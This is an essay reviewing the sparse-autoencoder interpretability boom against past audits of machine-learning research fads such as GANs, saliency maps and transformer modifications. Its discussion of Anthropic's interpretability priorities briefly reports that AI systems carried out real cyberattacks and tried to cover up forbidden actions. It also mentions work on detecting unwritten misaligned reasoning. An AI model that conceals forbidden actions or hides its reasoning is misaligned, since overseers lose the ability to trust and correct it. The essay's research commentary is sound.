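Research on probes lost less to the boom, because probes were already well understood and never entirely neglected. As early as 2023, someone could have trained a probe much like Smith and colleagues' detector of harmful requests. The field mainly lacked labelled data about deception, dangerous requests and other safety problems, and evidence on how well probes trained on that data would work in unfamiliar situations. Starting this work a year earlier would have been useful, though less so because the models of 2023 and 2024 were not capable enough to need close monitoring.

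Weight decomposition is a more ambitious alternative. It tries to break down a model's weights, which determine what the model does on every text, rather than its activity on particular texts. In principle this could describe the model's mechanisms more directly, because it depends less on which examples a researcher recorded. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* describes a related programme at Apollo Research, which aimed to split networks into components more carefully than SAEs do and in a way better suited to computation. Apollo had between 10 and 50 FTEs and also ran evaluations, so only a handful of people can have been working on this.

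A few more people might have made a real difference to such a small programme. But one of its leading figures, Lee Sharkey, had co-written the first paper on SAEs in language models. Experience with SAEs evidently led some researchers to look for something better, and it's unclear whether they would have started sooner without that experience.

Practical safety work may be the larger omission. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from its long-term aim of breaking models down into components and fully understanding them. The team now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move more than a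 year earlier.

The reasons Lindsey gives for this work mostly didn't exist in 2024, so they don't show that both teams should have been doing it all along. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and AI systems have since carried out real cyberattacks and tried to cover up forbidden actions, which someone now has to investigate. Two years ago there were fewer incidents to study, so the same people would have achieved less by studying them.

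### Whether the field avoided the hard problems

Some critics, including Dan Hendrycks, object to the prominence of mechanistic interpretability in general, not just SAEs. In a May 2025 essay with Laura Hiscott, Hendrycks argued that years of attempts to explain networks from their smallest parts had produced little of practical use. On this view, large models are complex systems like the weather or the brain, and there may be no explanation of their behaviour that is both accurate and short enough for a person to follow. Hendrycks would rather researchers work from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across the whole network.

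The headcounts partly weaken this complaint. About a fifth of the people in technical AI safety worked on interpretability in 2025, a prominent but not dominant share, and some of them already worked from the top down. Top-down methods have also had disappointments, since activation steering did clearly worse than prompting in AxBench. The neuron studies support both sides. If most neurons have one main function, the smallest parts are more readable than Hendrycks assumed. But a model that needs 286,000 of them for each token is still a good example of a system that is hard to explain briefly.

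John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly on theory, thinks the field's incentives steer researchers towards the wrong problems. *The Field of AI Alignment* describes how this can happen without anyone intending it. People arrive wanting to solve the central problems, make no visible progress, and drift towards more tractable ones. Those with results then attract the funding and students, so the next generation learns to work on tractable problems from the start. The ready-made interpretability projects described in the 2023 review fit this description well.

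An obvious reply is that researchers can find out they're wrong when they work on tractable problems. Within a year and a half, they found that SAEs did worse than probes, because they could measure performance. Theories about systems that don't exist yet can stay unrefuted indefinitely. Researchers also disagree about which hard problems matter, and many doubt that theory can solve them before very capable AI arrives. Sensible people might therefore choose SAEs for reasons other than careerism. This doesn't fully answer Wentworth, since a problem can be essential even if nobody has found a good way to measure progress on it.

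There's also little sign that the SAE boom drew people away from theory. Agent foundations shrank during the boom mainly because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long the centre of this work, gave up its programme and turned to policy. Some of its researchers continued the work elsewhere.

Nate Soares, who led that institute for years, argued in 2023 that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". He observed that people with promising approaches to the central problems tend to work in quite different ways, and that none of them would finish twice as fast with twice as many colleagues. If this is right, moving the people who spent 30 person-years on SAEs to the hard problems would at best have produced 30 more independent attempts, not 30 person-years of progress.

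The value of moving people depends on each person's chance of finding an approach good enough to pursue. If it's 0.5%, there is a 14% chance that at least one of 30 people succeeds, which could easily justify moving them. If it's 0.05%, the chance is 1.5%. Someone who chose SAEs because they like running experiments is probably closer to the lower figure, or below it. Wentworth's remedy is accordingly more about recruiting people with the talent and training for hard theoretical work than about converting people already in the field.

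Interpretability researchers can build on each other's work more easily, because they can share tools and divide up experiments, but the last people to join a crowded method still add little. They would probably have contributed most by moving to an area where researchers can also build on each other's work but few were doing so, such as AI control, realistic datasets for probes, or a fair test of neurons.

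## What bursts of research in mainstream machine learning produced

Mainstream machine learning has had many bursts of research on new methods, some involving more people than the whole alignment field. After several of these bursts, a small group retrained the competing methods under equal conditions and checked which of the reported gains were real. These audits give some idea of what is gained when many researchers work on a fashionable method.

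### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014, and researchers soon proposed many variants, often with new loss functions (the formulas that training minimises).

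In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared seven versions of the GAN, two of them from the 2014 paper. Almost all the versions had the same architecture. For each version, they tried 100 random choices of training settings, such as the learning rate, on each of four image collections. They then retrained the best configurations 50 times from different random starting points. Repeating the experiments on a single graphics processor would take almost seven years.

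They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). To calculate it, researchers run real and generated images through an image classifier and compare the classifier's internal activity on the two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average activities, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower values are better. If the activity were a single number, the formula would give the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations.

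| Method | Digits | Clothing | Objects | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of the two 2014 GANs | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| Variational autoencoder (not a GAN) | 23.8 | 58.7 | 155.7 | 85.7 |

Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any variant consistently beat the better of the two original GANs, and concluded that most could reach similar scores with enough tuning. Their results favor the newer methods somewhat more than that conclusion suggests. The Wasserstein GAN had the lower average on all four collections, though its lead on digits was well within the variation between runs, and the gradient penalty made a large difference on faces. Still, someone with the resources to tune an older method well would often have done better than someone who tuned a newer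 one badly.

Work on GANs as a whole looks much better than the work on variants. All seven GANs beat the variational autoencoder, a popular alternative, on all four datasets.

Diffusion models, another alternative to GANs, got much less attention at first. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from an image step by step, so it can start from pure noise and end with a picture. Researchers proposed the idea in 2015, but *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Topology Optimization* (2022) attributes most of the later interest to a 2021 result. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) got better images than the best GANs of the time. The most worrying part of the GAN story is that the method that overtook GANs had been available for six years. It may not have been ready, though. Dhariwal and Nichol first had to find a better architecture through a series of experiments,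 and it's hard to know whether more people would have found one much sooner.

The field may then have dropped GANs too completely. According to *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023), a GAN with 166 million parameters produced images comparable to those of a diffusion model with 675 million, and diffusion models usually take longer to generate an image. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) argues that GANs' reputation for unstable training did lasting harm to research on them, and that the leading designs still resembled one from 2015.

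"The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline" changed the loss so that the discriminator scores each generated image relative to a real one, which makes it harder for the generator to ignore whole kinds of image. In a test with 1,000 kinds, a generator trained with the new loss produced all of them, while one trained with a conventional loss and the same stabilising penalties produced 693. In short training runs, removing the tricks from StyleGAN2, a leading GAN, worsened its FID on faces from 7.5 to 12.5. Adding the new loss and modern network components brought it down to 7.0. The fully trained model scored 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

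Adversarial training is also used to speed up diffusion models, which replaced GANs. Diffusion models are slow because they take many steps, so researchers train a faster copy that needs only one or a few, often with a discriminator to judge its images. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) describes eight such methods, and *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) calls GAN objectives widely used for this purpose. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) trained a one-step generator with only an adversarial loss, and it matched the best score of a leading rival method after about a ninth of the computing time. The GAN boom therefore produced a useful technique, although many of the variants from its first few years added little.

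### Gains that shrank against a fair baseline

Metric learning trains a network to give similar images similar lists of numbers, which helps with image search and face recognition. Papers in the late 2010s often reported that new losses more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a 2006 method that pulls images from the same class together and pushes images from different classes apart.

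*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) traced some of the reported gains in metric learning to a faulty baseline. A 2016 paper had trained the contrastive loss on only half as many pairs as there were images in a batch, so a batch of 32 images gave 16 pairs out of a possible 496. Most later papers copied the resulting low scores instead of running the old method themselves. Some also used a stronger network than the methods they compared against, and most chose their settings using the test data.

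Musgrave and colleagues trained the same network with each of 13 loss functions, tuned each one over 50 rounds without using the test data, and averaged ten training runs. They measured how often an image's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class. On photographs of birds, a loss function from 2006 came first with 68.1%. On cars it scored 81.8%, against 85.5% for the best method, and on products 73.1% against 76.2%. The newer loss functions brought some progress, but far less than their papers had reported.

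Neural architecture search, which uses an algorithm to design networks, had a similar problem. Early versions took thousands of processor-days. The obvious baseline is to try designs at random. In one published comparison on predicting text, a random search that tried only eight designs reached a perplexity of 59.4, while a leading method called DARTS reached 55.7 (lower is better).

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search a fairer test. Their version trains many random designs briefly, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times as long, and repeats. With about as much computing power as DARTS, it tried over 300 designs and reached 56.4, closing about four fifths of the gap with DARTS. The remaining 0.7 points were less than the difference between two runs of another method they tested, which scored 55.5 and 56.5.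 A hand-designed network did better, at 54.4, partly because of a component that the automatic designs didn't use. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent papers from leading conferences and found that none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

Neither random search with early stopping nor the contrastive loss was new, so other researchers could have run both comparisons earlier. But people who propose a method have little reason to spend weeks improving its competitors.

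### Disentangled representations and saliency maps

Two other booms resemble the one in SAEs more closely, because researchers wanted to make networks understandable.

Researchers working on disentangled representations tried to describe images with a short list of numbers, each tracking one factor such as size or colour, without telling the network what the factors were. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without further assumptions about the model and the data. Suppose size and brightness vary independently and follow bell curves with the same spread. Their sum and difference, suitably scaled, then also vary independently and follow the same bell curves. A network trained only on the images has no way to distinguish the original pair from the new one. SAEs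 assume that concepts add up as directions and that few are active at once. These assumptions rule out many of the alternatives, so the proof doesn't directly apply to SAEs.

Locatello and colleagues then trained 12,600 models, using six methods at six strengths on seven datasets with 50 random starting points each, and scored them on six measures of disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random starting point explained the other 41%. A lucky run of a worse method could therefore outscore a run of a better one. Chanin later found a similar problem with SAE benchmarks.

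Models that scored higher on disentanglement also didn't reliably let a classifier learn from fewer examples, which had been one of the main reasons to want disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues point out that none of the methods disentangled reliably, so this doesn't show that real disentanglement would be useless. In the longer *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), they add that a model may count as disentangled by one measure but not by another. Their audit also produced a software library and more than 10,000 trained models that others could use as baselines.

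Saliency maps are the nearest precedent in interpretability. They highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. The simplest kind shows how much a slight change to each pixel would change the network's score for a class. Researchers developed many refinements, often because they produced better-looking pictures.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the saliency maps changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks memorised the training images but could only guess on new ones. If a map explains what a network has learned, both changes should alter it a lot. The simplest maps and a method called GradCAM passed. Guided BackProp and a related method failed, because their maps stayed almost the same even as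 the network lost everything it had learned. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures. The methods that failed were mostly outlining objects, and people thought the outlines made sense.

For some other methods, the maps still looked similar after the weights were randomized, even though one measure of their similarity had dropped to zero. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that only two of the tested methods fully passed. The check has stayed in use longer than the methods that failed it, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new design.

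The delay in testing SAEs is harder to excuse because interpretability researchers had known since 2018 that an explanation of a network can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues did not publish their check of SAEs on larger language models until 2025.

### Booms that paid off

The burst of work on deep learning is the clearest success. After a large convolutional network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, many computer vision researchers switched to such networks. Musgrave and colleagues note that this dramatically improved nearly every part of the field, from classifying images to generating them.

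The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is another success. Researchers introduced it in 2017, and within four years it was the standard choice for processing text. They also published many modifications meant to improve it. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of these in one codebase and tested them on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation, but most gave no meaningful improvement.

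To make the comparison fair, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 modifications to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct. They also tried 25 further settings for one modification, the Universal Transformer, but still couldn't get it to match the ordinary transformer. Most of the modifications that helped were small changes, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the same codebase. One of them, a gated layer called SwiGLU, reduced the model's prediction error by almost 3% without requiring more computation and is now common in language models.

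Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 other modifications on a model of 1.2 billion parameters. Only two improvements over the baseline remained statistically significant after a strict correction for testing so many modifications at once. One of those two modifications then failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. Another modification raised prediction error by just 2.4% but cut accuracy on practical tasks by 16 percentage points, so it would have looked nearly harmless judged by prediction error alone. Zhao and colleagues didn't tune the modifications individually, which may have handicapped some.

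A successful burst of research can therefore still include a lot of work that leads nowhere. Nobody could have known in advance that SwiGLU would be one of the few winners, so the failed attempts were part of the search, and SwiGLU's benefit to later models may well have outweighed the effort spent on many of them. But the field could have avoided waiting more than three years for a fair comparison.

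### How long the audits took

| Boom | Approximate start | Audit | Years | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN variants | 2014 | November 2017 | 3½ | Unequal tuning |
| Saliency maps | 2014 | October 2018 | 4 | Judging explanations by eye |
| Metric learning | 2016 | March 2020 | 4 | Faulty baselines, tuning on test data |
| Architecture search | 2016 | February 2019 | 2 | Random baselines with very few tries |
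| Disentangled representations | 2016 | November 2018 | 2 | Lucky runs, no demonstrated use |
| Transformer modifications | 2017 | February 2021 | 3½ | Gains tied to one implementation |

The starting dates are debatable, especially for saliency maps, whose simplest form predates 2014. Even so, two to four years is typical, while the broad comparisons of SAEs with simpler methods took 15 to 17 months. Alignment researchers were fairly quick by this standard, but they also had an easier job, since they could borrow existing checks and use much better hardware.

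Larger fields evidently weren't audited sooner. Two people wrote the audit of architecture search, three wrote the one of metric learning, and 16 wrote the one of transformers. In alignment, too, methods with a few researchers got their first serious test about as soon as SAEs did.

Most of the disappointing work had weak baselines, unequal tuning or scores that didn't track the goal. In metric learning, a network with random weights scored 81 out of 100 on one popular measure. A GAN that only stored its training images would get a perfect FID score. Work in the SAE boom had similar problems, as it used reconstruction error as the score and had few strong baselines.

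Audits don't always change what researchers do. Zhao and colleagues found much the same thing that Narang and colleagues had found five years earlier. GANs kept their lead in image generation until a better method appeared.

### Why the list of cases is misleading

The number of rows in the table doesn't show that most booms are wasteful, because people usually audit a field when they suspect that something is wrong with it. Musgrave and colleagues list similar critiques of image classification, network pruning, information retrieval and recommender systems, but hardly anyone writes a paper to check whether deep learning was worth the effort.

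Audits can overstate how often booms disappoint. If 50 out of 100 booms pay off, and auditors examine 20 of the disappointing ones and 2 of the successful ones, then 91% of the audited booms are disappointing, although the true figure is 50%. The well-known successes are a biased sample too, because people remember deep learning and transformers for how much they changed the field. Many methods that attracted a crowd of researchers for a year or two probably faded without being audited or becoming well known.

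The audits also mostly compare variants of a method with each other or with an older version, which doesn't show whether the method was worth working on at all. Work on GANs and transformers was worthwhile, even though their variants did badly in these comparisons.

We also have to choose a reference class, the group of past cases to compare a new one with. A sceptic in 2023 had good reason to expect disappointment from SAEs if they belong with saliency maps and disentangled representations, but less reason if they belong with all new methods for neural networks, which include some enormous successes. The first group seems to me the closer match, because researchers hoped both of its methods would make networks understandable and judged both by scores or pictures with no proven connection to usefulness. But two cases are far too few to give a probability.

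The audits better support the narrower prediction that most reported gains of one variant over another will turn out to be small when a burst of research relies on weak baselines and on scores unconnected to its goal.

### Methods that may have come too early

A method can also lose for reasons unrelated to its merits. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, while better ideas look like failures. The standard example is neural networks, which needed an enormous number of simple calculations and took off once researchers could run them on graphics processors built for video games.

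*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes a benefit and a drawback of concentrating on methods that suit graphics processors. This focus made deep learning advance quickly after 2012, but as chips become more specialised for transformers, alternatives that might be better in the long run become more expensive to try. The free SAEs for Gemma models may have had similar effects in alignment.

A negative result on SAEs might therefore be out of date in a few years. The discouraging early results on individual neurons may already be out of date, partly because AI agents can now help interpret neurons. Agents could also help with SAEs, especially for exploring a model, which requires looking through a huge number of features.

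However, supporters of any failed method can say that it came too early, so the argument is weak unless they can name what was missing. For detecting known concepts with SAEs, it's hard to see what was missing. Ordinary probes still performed better after more than a year of well-funded work on SAEs.

### Why alignment can afford less waste

Alignment has far fewer researchers than mainstream machine learning. If 1% of researchers work on an unfashionable alternative, that is 100 people in a field of 10,000, enough for several competing teams, but only six in a field of 600, roughly the size of technical AI safety in 2025. When the same share of researchers crowds into one method, a smaller field is therefore more likely to leave a promising alternative with nobody working on it. But a small field also produces fewer near-identical papers, and its members can more easily find out what the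 others are doing.

Alignment also has no agreed score. FID has serious flaws, but everyone in image generation used it, so Dhariwal and Nichol could show in a single paper that diffusion models had overtaken GANs. Nobody could publish an equally convincing number for a new alignment method, because the real test is how the method works on systems that don't exist yet. As a result, researchers could take longer to notice a better method and could keep supporting a worse one.

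The most important difference is that alignment research may have a deadline. Image generation lost little of lasting importance in the six years before diffusion models got attention, and researchers could return to GANs in 2025 and still find a use for them. If very capable AI arrives within a few years, alignment researchers may not have time to correct a mistake that slowly. Even the two years it took researchers to establish a fair baseline for architecture search would be a large part of the time left.

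## Judging the bets by what was known when they were made

Anyone who judges the SAE boom today knows how the method performed against simpler ones, which researchers in 2023 did not. Psychologists have measured how much knowing the outcome distorts people's judgement. Enough statements survive from 2023 and 2024 to compare today's verdicts with what people thought then.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

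Hindsight bias is the tendency, once you know a result, to think it was more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. Some students estimated the chances of four possible results without knowing what had happened. Others made the same estimates after reading that one of the four had occurred, which was usually false. Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%.

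Across 24 comparisons of this kind, learning a result raised the probability people gave it by 10.8 percentage points on average and roughly doubled the odds. It also changed which facts they considered relevant. Trying to ignore the result hardly helped. The increase was still 9.2 points when students answered as if they didn't know the result, and 8.7 points when they guessed what uninformed students had answered.

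FORRT's record of attempts to repeat the experiment, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success and two failures. The success had 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found a pooled effect of only 0.12. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about a third of a standard deviation.

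Hindsight bias about research results is the kind most relevant to this dispute. In a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff, people who had seen a study's results found them less surprising than people who only imagined getting them. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one replication, which succeeded with 608 participants and an effect size of 0.40. So this bias is probably real but modest.

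Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision higher if it turned out well, even when people know exactly what the odds were. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a heart operation would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students gave the physician's decision to operate an average rating of 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died. Seven of the eight students the researchers asked afterwards said outcomes shouldn't count, but those seven showed the bias too.

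Baron and Hershey found the same pattern with money. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision of a man who could take either $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. They rated gambling 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated taking the $200 higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

This bias has replicated better. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The effects ranged from 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and the effect was 0.64 among people who said outcomes shouldn't count.

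Both biases can make the work on SAEs look worse or better than it deserves. SAEs lost to linear probes in March 2025, which may make the original decision to try them look more foolish than it was. The recent success with individual neurons may have a similar effect to the winning gamble that the man turned down. Attribution graphs grew out of SAE research and turned out to be useful, which can make careless decisions look wise. But other people's later success doesn't improve the reasons someone had for spending 2024 on small adjustments to an SAE's sparsity penalty.

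### How much a failure should count

Outcomes are sometimes relevant to judging a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a result can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew when we can't find that out directly. It can also improve estimates for similar future decisions. The failure of SAEs at detection is a good reason to expect less from the next method of the same kind, even if trying SAEs was the right decision.

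A short calculation shows how weak the clue is for long shots. Suppose a funder can't see a team's reasoning and thinks it equally likely that the team has good or poor judgement. Teams with good judgement choose long shots that succeed 30% of the time, and teams with poor judgement choose ones that succeed 15% of the time. If the team's project fails, the chance that it has good judgement is

0.5 × 0.70 / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 0.45

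So a failure should lower the funder's confidence only from 50% to 45%, while a success should raise it to 67%. Five independent failures would lower it to 27%.

A failure is much more informative when the project was supposed to be a safe bet. If teams with good judgement succeed at such projects 90% of the time and teams with poor judgement 60%, one failure lowers the chance that a team has good judgement from 50% to 20%. An unplanned by-product shouldn't change the funder's opinion of a team if both kinds of team are equally likely to produce one.

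About a hundred people bet on SAEs, but all their bets depended on the same facts about how models work, so they shouldn't be counted as a hundred separate failures. Much of their reasoning is public, and the more of it we can read, the less we should rely on the outcome to judge it.

### A verdict that keeps changing

It also isn't clear which outcome we would judge the bets by. In April 2025, a month after Google DeepMind's negative results, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published an essay arguing for more work on interpretability and describing its growing uses in science. He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. In 2026, better steering results made SAEs look more promising again, but they also looked less necessary because researchers had returned to studying individual neurons.

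In *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* (2026), Goodfire grouped related SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B and found that each group could trace out a larger curved structure in the model's activity, while a single feature covers only a fragment of it. Goodfire considers this a clear success but doubts that post-processing SAE features is the most efficient way to find such structures, and is developing other designs.

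A field's mood may also affect how harshly it judges a setback. *Methodological disaster zone* points out that post-training researchers have had supposed breakthroughs that turned out to come from contaminated data. They carried on and made progress, while some interpretability researchers responded to setbacks by declaring a crisis. If we graded a 2023 decision by its results, we would already have had to change the grade several times.

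### What people said before March 2025

When Anthropic announced *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023, it said that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was, for the first time, "engineering rather than science". There was some good evidence for this optimism. A rater who didn't know which was which found SAE features much more interpretable than neurons, and SAEs trained on different models learned largely similar features.

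But all of this came from very small models, and Bricken and colleagues still had the scientific problem of finding a satisfactory way to measure whether an SAE had worked. The remark was therefore overconfident even by the evidence of the time. Anthropic's researchers later became more careful. In July 2024 Chris Olah, who led the work, published *The Next Five Hurdles*, a list of remaining problems.

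By then, outsiders had quantified some of their doubts. On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, who led the 2023 catalogue of RLHF's weaknesses, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. The paper, which covered Claude 3 Sonnet, came out later that month.

| What the paper might contain | Casper's probability | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
| People judging whether features look coherent | 99% | Yes |
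| Edits to behaviour, chosen because they work well | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful kind of task | 80% | Yes |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
| Fine-tuning through the SAE that beats standard methods | 20% | No |
| Making the model safer against harmful behaviours that weren't in that data | 20% | No |
| Using the SAE to detect unusual inputs | 15% | No |
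| Training the model to resist attacks on its SAE features | 10% | No |
| Finding and fixing a flaw that wasn't in that data | 5% | No |
| Making any edit a person asks for | 5% | No |

Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p for each thing it didn't do, where p is the predicted probability. The total was −0.74, and Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed. But the shortfall was small, because the probabilities add up to 3.74 of the ten things and the paper did three. The forecasts were also good. If the items were independent, this exact set of results had about a 25% chance, more than any other set.

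Casper's more important complaint was that Anthropic hadn't compared SAEs with other ways of changing a model's behaviour. Casper praised the experiments and thought SAEs could well prove useful. But Casper saw mostly selected examples, and worried that Anthropic was overselling them as safety work. Some readers replied that it was important to know whether SAEs worked on large models at all, and that outsiders could run the comparisons but not the scaling experiment.

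The predictions also depended on what Anthropic chose to put in one paper, so they were only an indirect test of what SAEs could do. A small forecasting market on Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, partly fixed this because it covered work from the whole field up to 26 May 2025. The answer was no, though eight out of ten is a demanding target.

A more technical warning was about how much of a model's behaviour SAEs preserve. Researchers can replace a layer's activity with an SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model gets at predicting text. They often reported the result as

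loss recovered = 1 − (L′ − L) / (L₀ − L)

where L is the model's normal prediction error, L′ is the error with the SAE inserted, and L₀ is the error after setting the layer's activity to zero. If these are 2, 3 and 13, the SAE recovers 91% of the loss, which sounds excellent. But setting a whole layer to zero practically destroys the model, so almost anything looks good in comparison. An increase from 2 to 3 is actually very large, because the last improvements in prediction error take the most computing power to achieve.

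Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, proposed in 2024 to measure instead how much computing power it would take to train a model as good as the one with the SAE inserted. For the best SAEs, it was usually less than a tenth of what the original model had taken, and perhaps less than a hundredth. The best case Bushnaq knew of was OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4, at about a tenth. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (2024) gives the same figure among the method's limitations.

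This was strong evidence that SAEs missed a lot, but weaker evidence that they were useless, since a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power can still do a great deal. The conversion to computing power is also uncertain because it relies on estimated scaling curves. In the discussion of Bushnaq's point, another researcher guessed that SAEs could be useful despite the loss and suggested judging them by how well they perform on practical tasks.

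In August 2024, Lewis Smith of the Google DeepMind team questioned the theory behind SAEs in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith agreed that models represent many things as directions in their activity, but doubted that everything a model does works this way, with each direction having a meaning a person can understand. A model might use a direction to count the steps of some internal procedure, which would be hard to recognise from the text alone. It might also choose a good chess move without storing the rule anywhere, just as a person can have a skill without being able to state it. If so, no list of features would completely describe the model.

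Smith said SAEs could be useful even if the strong hypothesis was false, and wasn't trying to end work on them. But Smith wanted the field to be clear about "the exact bet we are making". One reader agreed and complained, "Too many eggs are falling in the same basket".

In a later review of the post, Smith regretted not having been more confident, and recalled hedging to avoid writing that SAEs were doomed. This may be true, but what Smith wrote in 2024 is better evidence of Smith's views at the time, because hindsight bias distorts people's memories of how confident they were. In a study that Fischhoff describes, people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Afterwards, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they thought had occurred.

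### Whether the disappointment was foreseeable

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) come close to claiming that the field's failure was foreseeable. They write that it should perhaps not surprise us, and Hendrycks mentions having pointed out limitations in interpretability for years.

Besides saliency maps, they can cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT, in which a neuron seemed to respond to a clear pattern until the researchers tried a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task and still explained it only partially. More general warnings were also public. *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) argued that running a complex agent may be the most efficient way to predict what it will do. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*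 (August 2023) questioned whether methods like saliency maps had any practical use. A careful reader in October 2023 therefore had good reason to think that SAEs would probably disappoint.

But these arguments apply to interpretability in general, so they can't be used to tell SAEs from a method that would have worked. A person who expects every new method to fail will be right most of the time without knowing much about any of them. The essay's newsletter version also treats a setback for one method as a setback for the whole field. It says that Google DeepMind was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability, while the version on the AI Frontiers website correctly says that it was deprioritising SAEs.

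Casper had criticised the field for years and was one of its best-informed critics, but still expected SAEs to succeed at something useful. This is the best evidence that their failure wasn't obvious in advance. Later in 2024, Casper gave a 60% chance that the next major SAE paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would show a fix for a harmful behaviour that was competitive with standard methods. Nanda had also posted a forecasting market on whether SAEs or similar methods would beat baselines on a practical task within a year. It stood at 63%, which Casper thought was too low.

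One success on one task is a much lower bar than the transformation enthusiasts hoped for, though. Doubts about the larger hope were common and well argued. People could have foreseen that SAEs might not fully explain a model, and perhaps that they probably wouldn't. But nobody seems to have had good grounds in 2023 to predict that SAEs would lose to linear probes so consistently.

Fischhoff's average effect suggests roughly halving the odds people give in hindsight. Someone who now feels that SAEs always had an 80% chance of disappointing is giving odds of 4 to 1, which would become 2 to 1, or 67%. Given the mixed replications, the exact size of this correction isn't reliable, but its direction probably is. Correcting for hindsight also matters for future decisions. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that people who think the past held no surprises may be overconfident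 about what comes next.

### Three decisions

"Working on SAEs" combines several decisions that different people made at different times, and they deserve different grades.

Starting on SAEs in 2023 was a good decision because they were a direct way to test the superposition hypothesis, the early results were encouraging, and the first groups were small. The failure of earlier interpretability methods was a reason to put low odds on SAEs transforming interpretability, but under the search models, even low odds could justify a serious test.

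Scaling up before running baselines was a worse bet. Training SAEs on large models was reasonable, since nobody knew whether they would work there and only a few companies could find out. The mistake was doing so little else. Google DeepMind's team now calls its failure to use proxy tasks a tactical error. That judgment may count for less because the team made it after learning the results, but Casper made nearly the same complaint on the day Anthropic's paper came out, and cited researchers who had been asking for practical comparisons since 2016. Casper also knew that members of Anthropic's team were aware of the criticism.

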